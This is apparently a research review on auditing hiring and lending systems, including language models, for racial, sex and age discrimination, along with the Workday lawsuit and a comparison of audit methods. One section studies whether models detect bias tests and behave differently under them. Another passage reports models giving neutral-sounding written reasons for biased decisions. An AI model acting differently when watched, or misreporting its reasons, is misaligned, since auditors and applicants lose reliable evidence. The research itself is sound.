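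| Model and release date | Share of yes answers | Yes only to the white name | Yes only to the Black name | White rate minus Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 pairs | 443 pairs | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
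| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured white names. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and the other four showed no significant gap. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a correction for testing so many models. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex differences favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

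Gao and colleagues write that the racial gap in GPT-3.5 exceeds the human gap, which they give as 1.6 percentage points after adjusting for employer and occupation. But the average gap in the original experiment was 2.1 points, and adjustment should hardly change it, because each pair of applications to a vacancy contained one Black and one white name. GPT-3.5 therefore roughly matched the human gap in percentage points.

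The match means less than it seems to, because GPT-3.5 accepted 91 percent of applicants and the companies replied to about 24 percent. White names received about 2 percent more callbacks than Black names from GPT-3.5 and 9 percent more from the companies. The gap in refusals was larger for GPT-3.5, which turned down Black names about a quarter more often than white ones, while the companies did so 3 percent more often.

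Gao and colleagues suggest that models first shifted towards favouring Black names, and then towards neutrality, because of the training developers give them after they have learned from raw text. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, since the models also differ in size, data and developer. The claim of a reversal also depends on a single model from 2023.

A model can be very sensitive to names even when the average gap between races is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers for the two names in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12 percent of the total, but the differences in each direction almost cancelled out. Some of these differences may be due to particular names and others to chance, and only repeating the requests could separate the two. If names caused many of them, individual applicants would have reason to complain even though neither race did worse on average.

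### Thirty-six comparisons without a clear gap

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question explains why studies disagree. A benchmark on charitable aid by Martin Lukk (2026) had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage. In each field, they combined 40 names with each of 12 profiles and asked five models to rate the applications from 1 to 5, accept or refuse them, and rank them in groups of four.

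The 36 planned contrasts covered three fields, three kinds of question and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women against men). None was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the racial gap in yes answers averaged 0.2 percentage points across the models, with a confidence interval that stayed within half a point of zero. Black names got slightly higher ratings than white names, by 0.047 points in hiring (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points in lending (0.016 to 0.074), so a small advantage in ratings is still plausible.

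The hiring result does not directly contradict that of Gao and colleagues. Only one model appears in both studies, Qwen3.5-397B, for which Gao and colleagues found a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names. Changing the name can change a decision only if the application is close to the model's cutoff. Perhaps few of the 12 profiles were that close, whereas the larger study paired its applicants with thousands of jobs.

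The order in which candidates were listed affected their ranks about as much as their names did. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on ranks was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two could be due to chance. An employer who always listed applicants alphabetically could give some of them a small advantage.

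Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false racial gap because their schedule had accidentally put more of the Black names on weaker applications. Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower under one version of the instructions, but the effect of the wording fell to −0.01 when they compared names on the same applications. Experiments with language models can therefore reintroduce the confounding that name-swapping is meant to remove.

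In lending, the models approved loans for Black and white names at similar rates. But in an earlier study of mortgage underwriting, Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) varied the applicant's race on real loan applications, and language models from three developers recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. The gaps were largest for people with low credit scores, and telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals. The two studies used different models and different loans, so the later result does not show that the problem has gone away.

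### Different cues and different questions

The same model can appear to favour women in one test and men in another. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini answered yes 1.85 percentage points more often for women than for men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked it and four other models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. When told to act as a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 a year more for the male versions. All five models gave higher estimates for the male versions in both of the roles they were assigned, with average differences of 0.98 to 2.82 percent. Racial differences were less consistent.

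Keita and colleagues changed more than the name. In one pair, Mrs. Emily Walker was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". An employer might legitimately pay more for a technical lead. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied this wording separately from the line with the name, title and pronouns:

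- Wording typical of men raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role.
- A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert with fairness training.

Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the full difference. The rest came from how the résumé described the person. Leavitt's question about accents and criminal records also applies to this remainder, because it could be debated whether it counts as part of the effect of sex.

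The choice of signal also matters for race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, had three models give advice on health, pay and the law to users whose race they signalled by name, by dialect, by earlier conversations or by an explicit label. For each signal, they recorded how adding it changed the answers to thousands of questions, and then correlated these changes between signals.

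| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black names from different lists | about 0.99 |
| Same race, different kinds of signal | about 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same kind of signal | about 0.98 |

The models' answers depended more on the kind of signal, such as a name or a dialect, than on the race it suggested. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with some signals and less favourable answers with others. A test that finds no gap between names therefore cannot rule out a gap between dialects.

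Models can also fail to pick up the race a résumé is meant to signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the race in a sample of their résumés, the models recognised the Black versions almost every time but the white versions only 8 percent of the time. For the white versions, they mostly answered that they could not tell. The study's comparisons of Black and white applicants may therefore be comparing Black applicants with applicants of no stated race.

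Race and sex can also interact. A 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues, which Keita and colleagues summarise, had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. The model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Averaging over men and women could hide the penalty for Black men.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias worked in bare prompts but stopped working when the prompts included realistic context, such as a description of the company. According to Keita and colleagues, the resulting differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. That is four times the largest racial gap in the study of 14 models, whose prompts gave only the company's name, the job title, the location and the date.

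### Models that recognise a test

People may behave better than usual when they know they are being tested for bias, and language models might too. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names associated with different races and allowed them to rank candidates equally, which the models did every time. When the researchers later asked an open-ended question about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time.

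The ties neither reveal nor rule out a hidden preference, because equal ranks are the sensible answer for identical applications. The models also tied every group of applications that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood, and their responses described those requests as fairness tests just as often.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications and rotating the names across many groups. This makes each request look ordinary but still lets researchers estimate the average effect of a name. When given a list of possible purposes, the models picked the fairness test for 70 percent of the disguised requests, but they mentioned it for only 2 percent when asked an open-ended question. The list seems to have suggested the answer, since the models also picked the fairness test from it for 74 percent of similar requests that contained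 no racial contrast.

In the disguised hiring test, extended to 750 groups of candidates, Black and white names differed in rank by 0.008 positions (confidence interval −0.044 to 0.060). These five models are therefore unlikely to have a sizeable penalty in hiring that disappears when they recognise a test. The lending and triage tests were too small to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found.

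### How long a result lasts

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which remains valid for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined whether a language model stays the same for that long. The task was to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, when only the founders' names, pronouns and universities varied.

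Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, only one of them, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and by the same route. When Facchini sent it identical prompts, its overall pattern of preferences had changed significantly (*p* = 0.005). In the first test, it gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than founders with white American names, but this advantage was gone in the second. A repeat five weeks later showed a much smaller change.

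The evidence for each individual change is weaker than the evidence for the overall shift. The test used only three names for each combination of sex and origin, and no individual change remained significant after Facchini accounted for differences between names and for multiple tests. Nobody can tell from the answers whether the provider changed how it ran the model or replaced it.

Replacement models also differed from their predecessors, although every model in every round favoured women and graduates of elite universities. In DeepSeek's older model, an elite degree mainly increased the amount invested. It raised the chance of getting any money by only 7 percentage points, compared with 33 in the successor. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought that the preference had shrunk. An elite degree is not a protected attribute, but a preference for one race could shift in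 the same way.

Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes, so an employer can have a valid audit of a model it no longer uses. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every answer and repeating the audit whenever the model changes, rather than just once a year.

### From a model to a hiring system

All these experiments test a model with a prompt that the researchers wrote. A hiring product may remove names, combine several models or use a cutoff chosen by the employer, and a recruiter may then ignore its recommendation. The experiments can therefore find a gap that disappears in the product, or miss one that the product creates.

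This can happen when one model summarises résumés for another. In *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote nearly a million summaries of résumés under names from eight groups. Almost all the summaries left out the applicant's name, so swapping names at the second stage would have changed nothing, but the name could already have affected the summary. The facts stayed largely the same, while the sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job varied slightly with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences made the decisions less stable but did not consistently harm one group, so an audit that reports only average gaps would miss the effect.

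Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, test a ranking system instead. It converts résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and ranks candidates by how similar the lists are. In an example with five jobs and 100 invented candidates, adding signals of attributes such as sex, age or disability changed scores and shortlists only within the limits the researchers had set. Measures of rank stability and ranking quality produced borderline results. One of these was for the neutral version, which had no such signal, and this suggests that not every warning reflects bias. The example is closer to a real product than a single prompt is, but it contains no real applicants or hiring decisions.

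### The Workday case

The most prominent legal challenge to a deployed system is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its tools and was unsuccessful every time (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). One of the tools compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to a court order in the case.

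The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact. In May 2025 it let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective action, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using signs of disability such as gaps in work history, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says that its technology considers only qualifications.

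In September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that each employer decides whether to switch the tools on and whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined (*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). A hearing on both motions is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

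Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed tools and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is little help in judging the tools' effect, because people who sue over rejections will mostly describe rejections, whichever employer they applied to. Rejection is also the usual result. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications.

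A name-swapping test could not settle the case either. A tool that ignores names would pass it, but could still give lower scores to older, disabled or Black applicants based on other résumé details. Researchers could vary some of these details too, such as Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have signalled his race. But a claim of disparate impact needs evidence on how often the tools favoured real applicants from each group, and on whether the criteria behind any gap were relevant to the job.

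When Judge Lin allowed the collective action over age discrimination, she said statistics could prove the net effect of a unified policy even if the effect varied between employers, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Such statistics may be hard to produce for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' data do not include applicants' ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyse age and offered no opinion on causation.

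## Where the tests agree and where they conflict

Two sound tests can give different results for the same hiring software. A researcher who swaps the names on résumés may find no difference, while another who compares how often the software recommends real Black and white applicants may find a large one. Both can be right, because swapping names leaves the rest of each résumé unchanged, while real applicants' résumés can differ in other ways.

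| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | Assumption that carries the result | How it fails | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark regression | Group, across real applicants | Recorded qualifications or risk | No unrecorded factor both differs between groups and affects the decision | Missing variables; controls that the decision-maker has shaped | Discrimination already built into the controls |
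| Outcome test on averages | Group, among accepted applicants | Nothing | Average outcomes reflect outcomes at the margin | Infra-marginality | Arbitrary refusals; accurate statistical discrimination |
| Outcome test at the margin | Leniency of a randomly assigned officer | The mix of applicants each officer sees | Lenient officers approve everyone that strict ones would | Officers judge files differently or pursue other goals | Arbitrary refusals; accurate statistical discrimination |
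| Combined test of approvals and repayment | Group, among all applicants and among borrowers | Nothing | The ratio between the groups only rises or only falls with risk | One group is easier to judge than the other | Double standards between groups that differ greatly in risk |
| Structural wage model | Group, across workers or plants | Productivity, as the model estimates it | The model of how employers set pay is right | Wrong production function or wage distribution | Refusals to hire, if the data cover only employees |
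| In-person audit | The tester's race or sex | Credentials and script | Partners differ in nothing else that matters | Unmatched traits; testers' expectations | Bias at qualification levels nobody tested |
| Correspondence study | A randomly assigned name | The rest of the application, on average | The name signals only the attribute, and applications do not affect one another | Names that signal class; unequal spreads of unseen traits | Bias at interviews; bias at untested qualification levels |
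| Attribute swap | The attribute, or a signal of it, in the input | The rest of the input | The input resembles what the system sees in use | Artificial prompts; weak signals | Effects that run through other inputs |
| Counterfactual fairness | The attribute and everything it causes | Background factors | The causal model is right | Wrong graph or effect size | Unequal treatment that offsets an earlier disadvantage |

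The last column matters most when a test finds no discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) argues that audits of people and of algorithms necessarily underestimate discrimination, partly because they examine one job search or credit application at a time while the harm builds up over a lifetime. This is a fair point about total harm, but an audit can still overstate discrimination in the one decision it covers, for instance if the white testers are more charming.

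### The three-score lender under each test

The lender from the section on outcome tests shows how far the tests' results can diverge. Of its 100 white applicants, 20 have a credit score of 580, 30 have 620 and 50 have 700. Of its 100 Black applicants, 40 have 580, 40 have 620 and 20 have 700. The table compares three versions of this lender. The first approves everyone who scores at least 620. The second raises the minimum to 700 for Black applicants only. The third keeps the minimum at 620 for everyone but arbitrarily refuses 28 of the 40 Black applicants who score exactly 620.

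| Test | One bar at 620 | Bar of 700 for Black applicants | 28 arbitrary refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap in approvals | 20 points | 60 points | 48 points |
| Regression on score | 0 | 35 points | 24.5 points |
| Paired audit, testers with 620 | 0 | 100 points | 70 points |
| Paired audit, testers with 580 or 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average default rate, white and Black borrowers | 4.25% and 6% | 4.25% and 2% | 4.25% and 4.25% |
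| Default rate at the margin, white and Black | 8% and 8% | 8% and 2% | 8% and 8% |
| Combined test | Inconclusive | Discrimination | Inconclusive |
| Attribute swap: Black applicants whose result changes | 0 | 40% | 28% |
| Counterfactual fairness: Black applicants whose result changes | 20% | 60% | 48% |

The first lender treats equal files equally, and the regression, the audits, the attribute swap and the marginal outcome test all correctly find no discrimination. The regression in the table compares applicants with identical scores. A researcher who assumed that approvals rise linearly with the score would find a 2-point advantage for Black applicants, because approval actually jumps at a cutoff score. Average default rates also make it look as if the lender favoured Black applicants.

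Counterfactual fairness gives a different answer because it also changes the score. Suppose that being Black lowers people's scores, and that each Black applicant would keep the same rank if they were white. The Black applicant ranked 30th from the bottom would then score 620 instead of 580, like the white applicant at that rank. In all, 20 of the 40 Black applicants whom the lender refuses would score 620 and get loans, but we can't tell which 20 because all 40 have the same score. If people's ranks in the two worlds were unrelated, on average 32 of the refused applicants would gain a loan and 12 of the approved ones would lose theirs, which is still a net gain of 20 loans.

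If race did not lower anyone's score, and the groups differed only because the bank advertised to wealthier white people, no applicant would fail the test. The result therefore depends on how applicants came by their scores, not on how the lender treated them, so a failure isn't evidence of disparate treatment. A claim of disparate impact would also be difficult to prove, because the score predicts default accurately and the lender has a good reason to use it.

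Most of the tests find a problem with the second lender, but they give different estimates of its size. Averaged over Black applicants' files, 40 points of the 60-point gap are direct discrimination and 20 come through the score. The 40 points come from Black applicants with a score of 620 whom the lender would have approved had they been white. Averaged over white applicants' files, the split is 30 points direct and 30 through the score. The regression gives a direct effect of 35 points because 70 of the 200 applicants have a score of 620. All of these figures are correct, and they differ only in whose files they average over.

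The audit is the least stable of the tests. It finds a gap of 100 points if the testers have scores of 620, but no gap if they have scores of 580 or 700. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), an early version of Kline and Walters's work on identifying discriminating employers, warns of the same problem in hiring. Many employers in these experiments may discriminate illegally without having discriminated against any of the fictitious applicants, because they would have rejected them all whatever their race. The federal test of small-business lenders had the opposite problem because it used only well-qualified borrowers.

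Audits and outcome tests differ most on the third lender. Testers with the right score would quickly discover its arbitrary refusals, which neither outcome test detects. Structural wage models can't be applied to loan records. The most similar method, the threshold test in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, would recover the second lender's two thresholds if it assumed the right shape for the distribution of risk, but the third lender's arbitrary refusals don't follow a threshold.

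Much of the conflict arises because the tests differ on which applicants count as equally qualified. Bohren, Hull and Imas argue in a 2023 version of their paper that every study of discrimination involves this choice, usually implicitly. They illustrate it with *Griggs*. The company's diploma rule treated Black and white workers with the same schooling alike, so a study that adjusted for schooling would have found no discrimination. But among workers equally able to do the job, the rule excluded a larger share of Black workers than white workers. For the first lender, matching people on their score gives a gap of zero, while matching them on what their score would have been without the effect of race gives a gap of 20 points.

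### Unseen traits when the decision-maker is an algorithm

Some of the assumptions in the table are easier to defend when an algorithm makes the decision, but a name can still suggest class as well as race. *What's in a Name?* (2024), an audit of language models, says that audits like its own do not target disparate treatment, because they identify the effect of a name rather than of race. That seems too strict as a general rule. A model that scores a résumé lower when the name is changed from Emily to Lakisha has treated two otherwise identical applications differently, and an employer would struggle to justify the difference even if the name also suggests class.

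The variance critique, in which employers respond to how widely a group's unseen traits vary, changes form when a model assesses applications. Neumark's correction relies on the random guesses an employer may make about what an application leaves out, and a model that always gives the same answer to the same file lacks this randomness. But its assessments may still be less accurate for one group, perhaps because it learned from fewer examples from that group. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, 2020) studies this case, in which the estimates are right on average for both groups but noisier for one.

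Suppose true quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error in the algorithm's estimate of quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 for group A and 1 for group B, and the algorithm selects anyone whose estimated quality is above 1.

| How the algorithm uses its assessments | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| Takes them at face value | 19% | 24% |
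| Adjusts each one for its reliability | 13% | 8% |

An algorithm that takes noisy assessments at face value selects more of group B, because lucky errors push more of its members above the threshold. An algorithm that allows for the noise, as Aigner and Cain's employer does, gives less weight to group B's high scores and selects fewer of its members. An attribute swap that keeps the raw assessment fixed detects unequal treatment only in the second algorithm, because only that one weights the same assessment differently by group. Emelianov proves that when a decision-maker takes such assessments at face value, requiring equal selection rates always improves the quality of the people selected. Equal rates would not improve on the algorithm that adjusts for reliability, because it already selects the people with the highest expected quality.

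Unequal accuracy also makes the combined test of approvals and repayment unreliable. Gaebler and Goel point out that unequal accuracy may itself result from discrimination. Under redlining, lenders ignored individual signs of creditworthiness to justify refusing minority applicants. A developer who leaves out information that would distinguish good applicants from bad ones in a minority group could produce the same pattern.

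### Which qualifications the test uses

Counterfactual test results depend on applicants' qualifications in almost the same way as audit results, because a name can change a yes-or-no answer only near the cutoff. A model that penalises Black names will look fair if all the résumés in the test are excellent, just as the second lender looks fair to testers who score 700.

The remedy is much easier to apply to an automated system than to people, because a researcher can run the swap on every file the system has received. For the second lender, this would show that exactly 40 of the 100 Black applicants would have got a loan if they had been white. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues came close to this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), using real applications for teaching jobs in a large US school district. They found moderate disparities by race and sex, which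 largely persisted when they changed the documents the models read or the wording of the task.

Researchers can also ask for a score or a salary instead of a yes or no, so that files far from the cutoff also provide evidence. But the result may then have little bearing on who gets an interview. Keita and colleagues note that earlier studies measured different outputs on different candidates, so two studies may disagree because of the outputs they measured rather than the models they tested.

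A stricter cutoff can reveal a gap that doesn't appear under an easier one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks found that an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates could bring out bias in models that had seemed fair, as could the company details mentioned earlier. Combining these elements sometimes changed the bias unpredictably, so the cutoff alone cannot explain it. The models also responded to an alumni group at a historically Black college when résumés had no names, and their written reasoning gave neutral justifications for the biased decisions. An auditor who read those justifications instead of swapping the signal would have missed the bias.

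### When applications affect one another

Correspondence studies usually assume that one application does not change the reply to another. In *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, however, Phillips (2019) found that applicants randomly placed alongside stronger rivals received more callbacks. In a 2017 draft that pooled seven experiments, Phillips estimated that improving one applicant's résumé raised the other applicants' response rates by 31 percent as much as it raised that applicant's own. This may be because employers judge the whole pool by its members and advertise again if it looks weak.

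This matters because of how researchers assign names. If they send two Black and two white applications to each vacancy, a Black applicant has one Black rival and two white ones, while a white applicant has two Black rivals and one white one. An employer who thinks less of Black applicants will therefore see the Black applicant in slightly better company. If a share δ of the penalty for a Black name spills over onto each rival,

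measured gap = direct effect × (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.2, a true gap of 3 points would appear as 2.4.

Phillips estimates that correcting for the effect raises measured discrimination by 30 percent on average, up from 19 percent in the draft. Both figures assume that a racial penalty spills over in proportion to its size, as other characteristics appear to. The direction of the correction is more credible than its size, and it fits Kline and Walters's imprecise finding that applicants did slightly worse when their rivals had Black names. Researchers can avoid the problem by sending one application per vacancy or by assigning each name independently of the others.

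The problem disappears for an algorithm that scores each application separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Gao and colleagues tested their 14 models this way. The problem returns when a system ranks candidates against each other, because adding one person to a fixed-length shortlist means removing another. Changing the name on one application then shows what that applicant lost, but adding up these losses across all Black applicants would overstate how many more of them an unbiased ranking would shortlist.

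Vohra and Ravikiran checked their ranking test by planting disparities of known size in the results and trying to recover them, which is hard to imagine doing with real employers. A planted disparity of 0.50 came out as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, although the second estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero. Their method could therefore reliably detect a large bias but not one as small as those earlier studies had reported.

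Algorithms create a new kind of dependence between employers, because one vendor can assess applicants for many companies. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and Bana (2026) studied real decisions by one such vendor, pymetrics. They analysed each of the 1,746 positions in their data separately, as US guidelines on adverse impact require, and found support for the view that hiring algorithms can have an adverse impact.

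They also expected shared algorithms to make outcomes more alike across employers. If five employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about 3 percent of people who apply to all five will be rejected everywhere. If all five use the same algorithm with the same settings, 50 percent will be. A correspondence study that treated these five employers as independent evidence would overstate its precision. The Urban Institute's 476 audits had a similar problem because they relied on only ten pairs of testers.

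### Judging an algorithm with data from an audit

Employers who automate screening often train a model on their own past decisions. If those decisions were discriminatory, the records are an equally poor guide to whom the model should select and whether it is fair. Computer scientists call this label bias, where the label is the recorded decision the model learns to predict.

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) measured the damage using data from Neumark, Burn and Button's correspondence study on age, which sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19 percent of applicants around 30 and 14 percent of middle-aged and older ones. The experimenters had given both groups comparable résumés, so callback rates should have been equal without discrimination, a benchmark that ordinary hiring records do not provide.

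The researchers trained two common kinds of model, a random forest and a neural network, to predict callbacks from the résumés, including the applicant's age. They judged fairness by the false positive rate, which is the share of applicants without a callback whom the model nevertheless selects:

disparity = false positive rate for younger applicants − false positive rate for older applicants

A positive number suggests that the model applies a lower standard to younger applicants. The researchers then tried a standard remedy, deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate.

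To judge the result, Sariola and colleagues also repaired the labels in the test data. For each résumé, they estimated how much being young raised the chance of a callback. They used this estimate to choose which younger applicants' callbacks to change to refusals and which older applicants' refusals to change to callbacks, changing the same number in each group until the callback rates matched. On the full data this would take about 400 changes in each group, or 2 percent of all labels. The table gives the random forest's disparity after the standard remedy, in percentage points, from the version of their paper published in 2026.

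| Data | Judged by employers' decisions | Judged by repaired labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | −3.1 | +4.2 |
| Discrimination by employers doubled | −3.8 | +13.3 |
| 90% of younger and 10% of older applicants speak Spanish | −8 | +14.5 |

The remedy seems to have made the model slightly favour older applicants when measured against the employers' decisions, but the model still favours younger ones when measured against the repaired labels. The sign can change because selecting an older applicant whom employers rejected for their age counts as a mistake when measured against the employers' decisions. The neural network's disparity on the repaired labels was 9.5 points, which is the source of the study's headline figure of about 10 percent. Repairing the training data as well reduced the random forest's disparity from 4.2 to 1.7 points, with a small loss of accuracy.

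For the last row of the table, Sariola and colleagues undid the balance that randomisation had given the data by dropping résumés until Spanish, which employers value, was far more common among young applicants. Real hiring records have many such imbalances, and this one widened the gap between the two results.

The study is convincing that employers' past decisions are an unreliable standard of fairness, but less so about the true size of the disparity. Randomisation justifies making the callback rates equal, but identifying which applicants lost a callback because of age depends on the random forest's estimates for individuals. The published algorithm also selects the older applicants for whom being young would have made the *least* difference, although the stated aim is to correct cases in which age was decisive. This may be an error in the write-up. Using the same repair for training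 and testing gives the repaired model an advantage.

Both models predict poorly. They were right about 78 percent of the time, while predicting that nobody would get a callback would have been right 84 percent of the time, so a firm would be unlikely to rely on either.

A simpler check would compare the share of each age group that the model selects. This requires no labels, since the model selects the same people whichever labels the researchers use to judge it. Because the résumés are comparable across age groups, the shares would show whether the model favours the young. Swapping the recorded age would show the same for each résumé. Comparing selection rates is the best use of audit data for testing algorithms, because equal rates are a sensible standard when qualifications are balanced.

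They are a much worse standard when qualifications differ. *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025) describes a further experiment in which the same data were changed to make one group of applicants better qualified. Popular methods for equalising outcomes then began to create discrimination. The three-score lender would face the same problem if a regulator told it to approve 80 percent of each group. It would have to approve 20 of the 40 Black applicants with a score of 580 and refuse all 20 white applicants with that score. If it happened to choose the right 20, it would satisfy counterfactual fairness, but a paired audit using testers with a score of 580 would find a 50-percentage-point gap in approval rates in favour of Black applicants.
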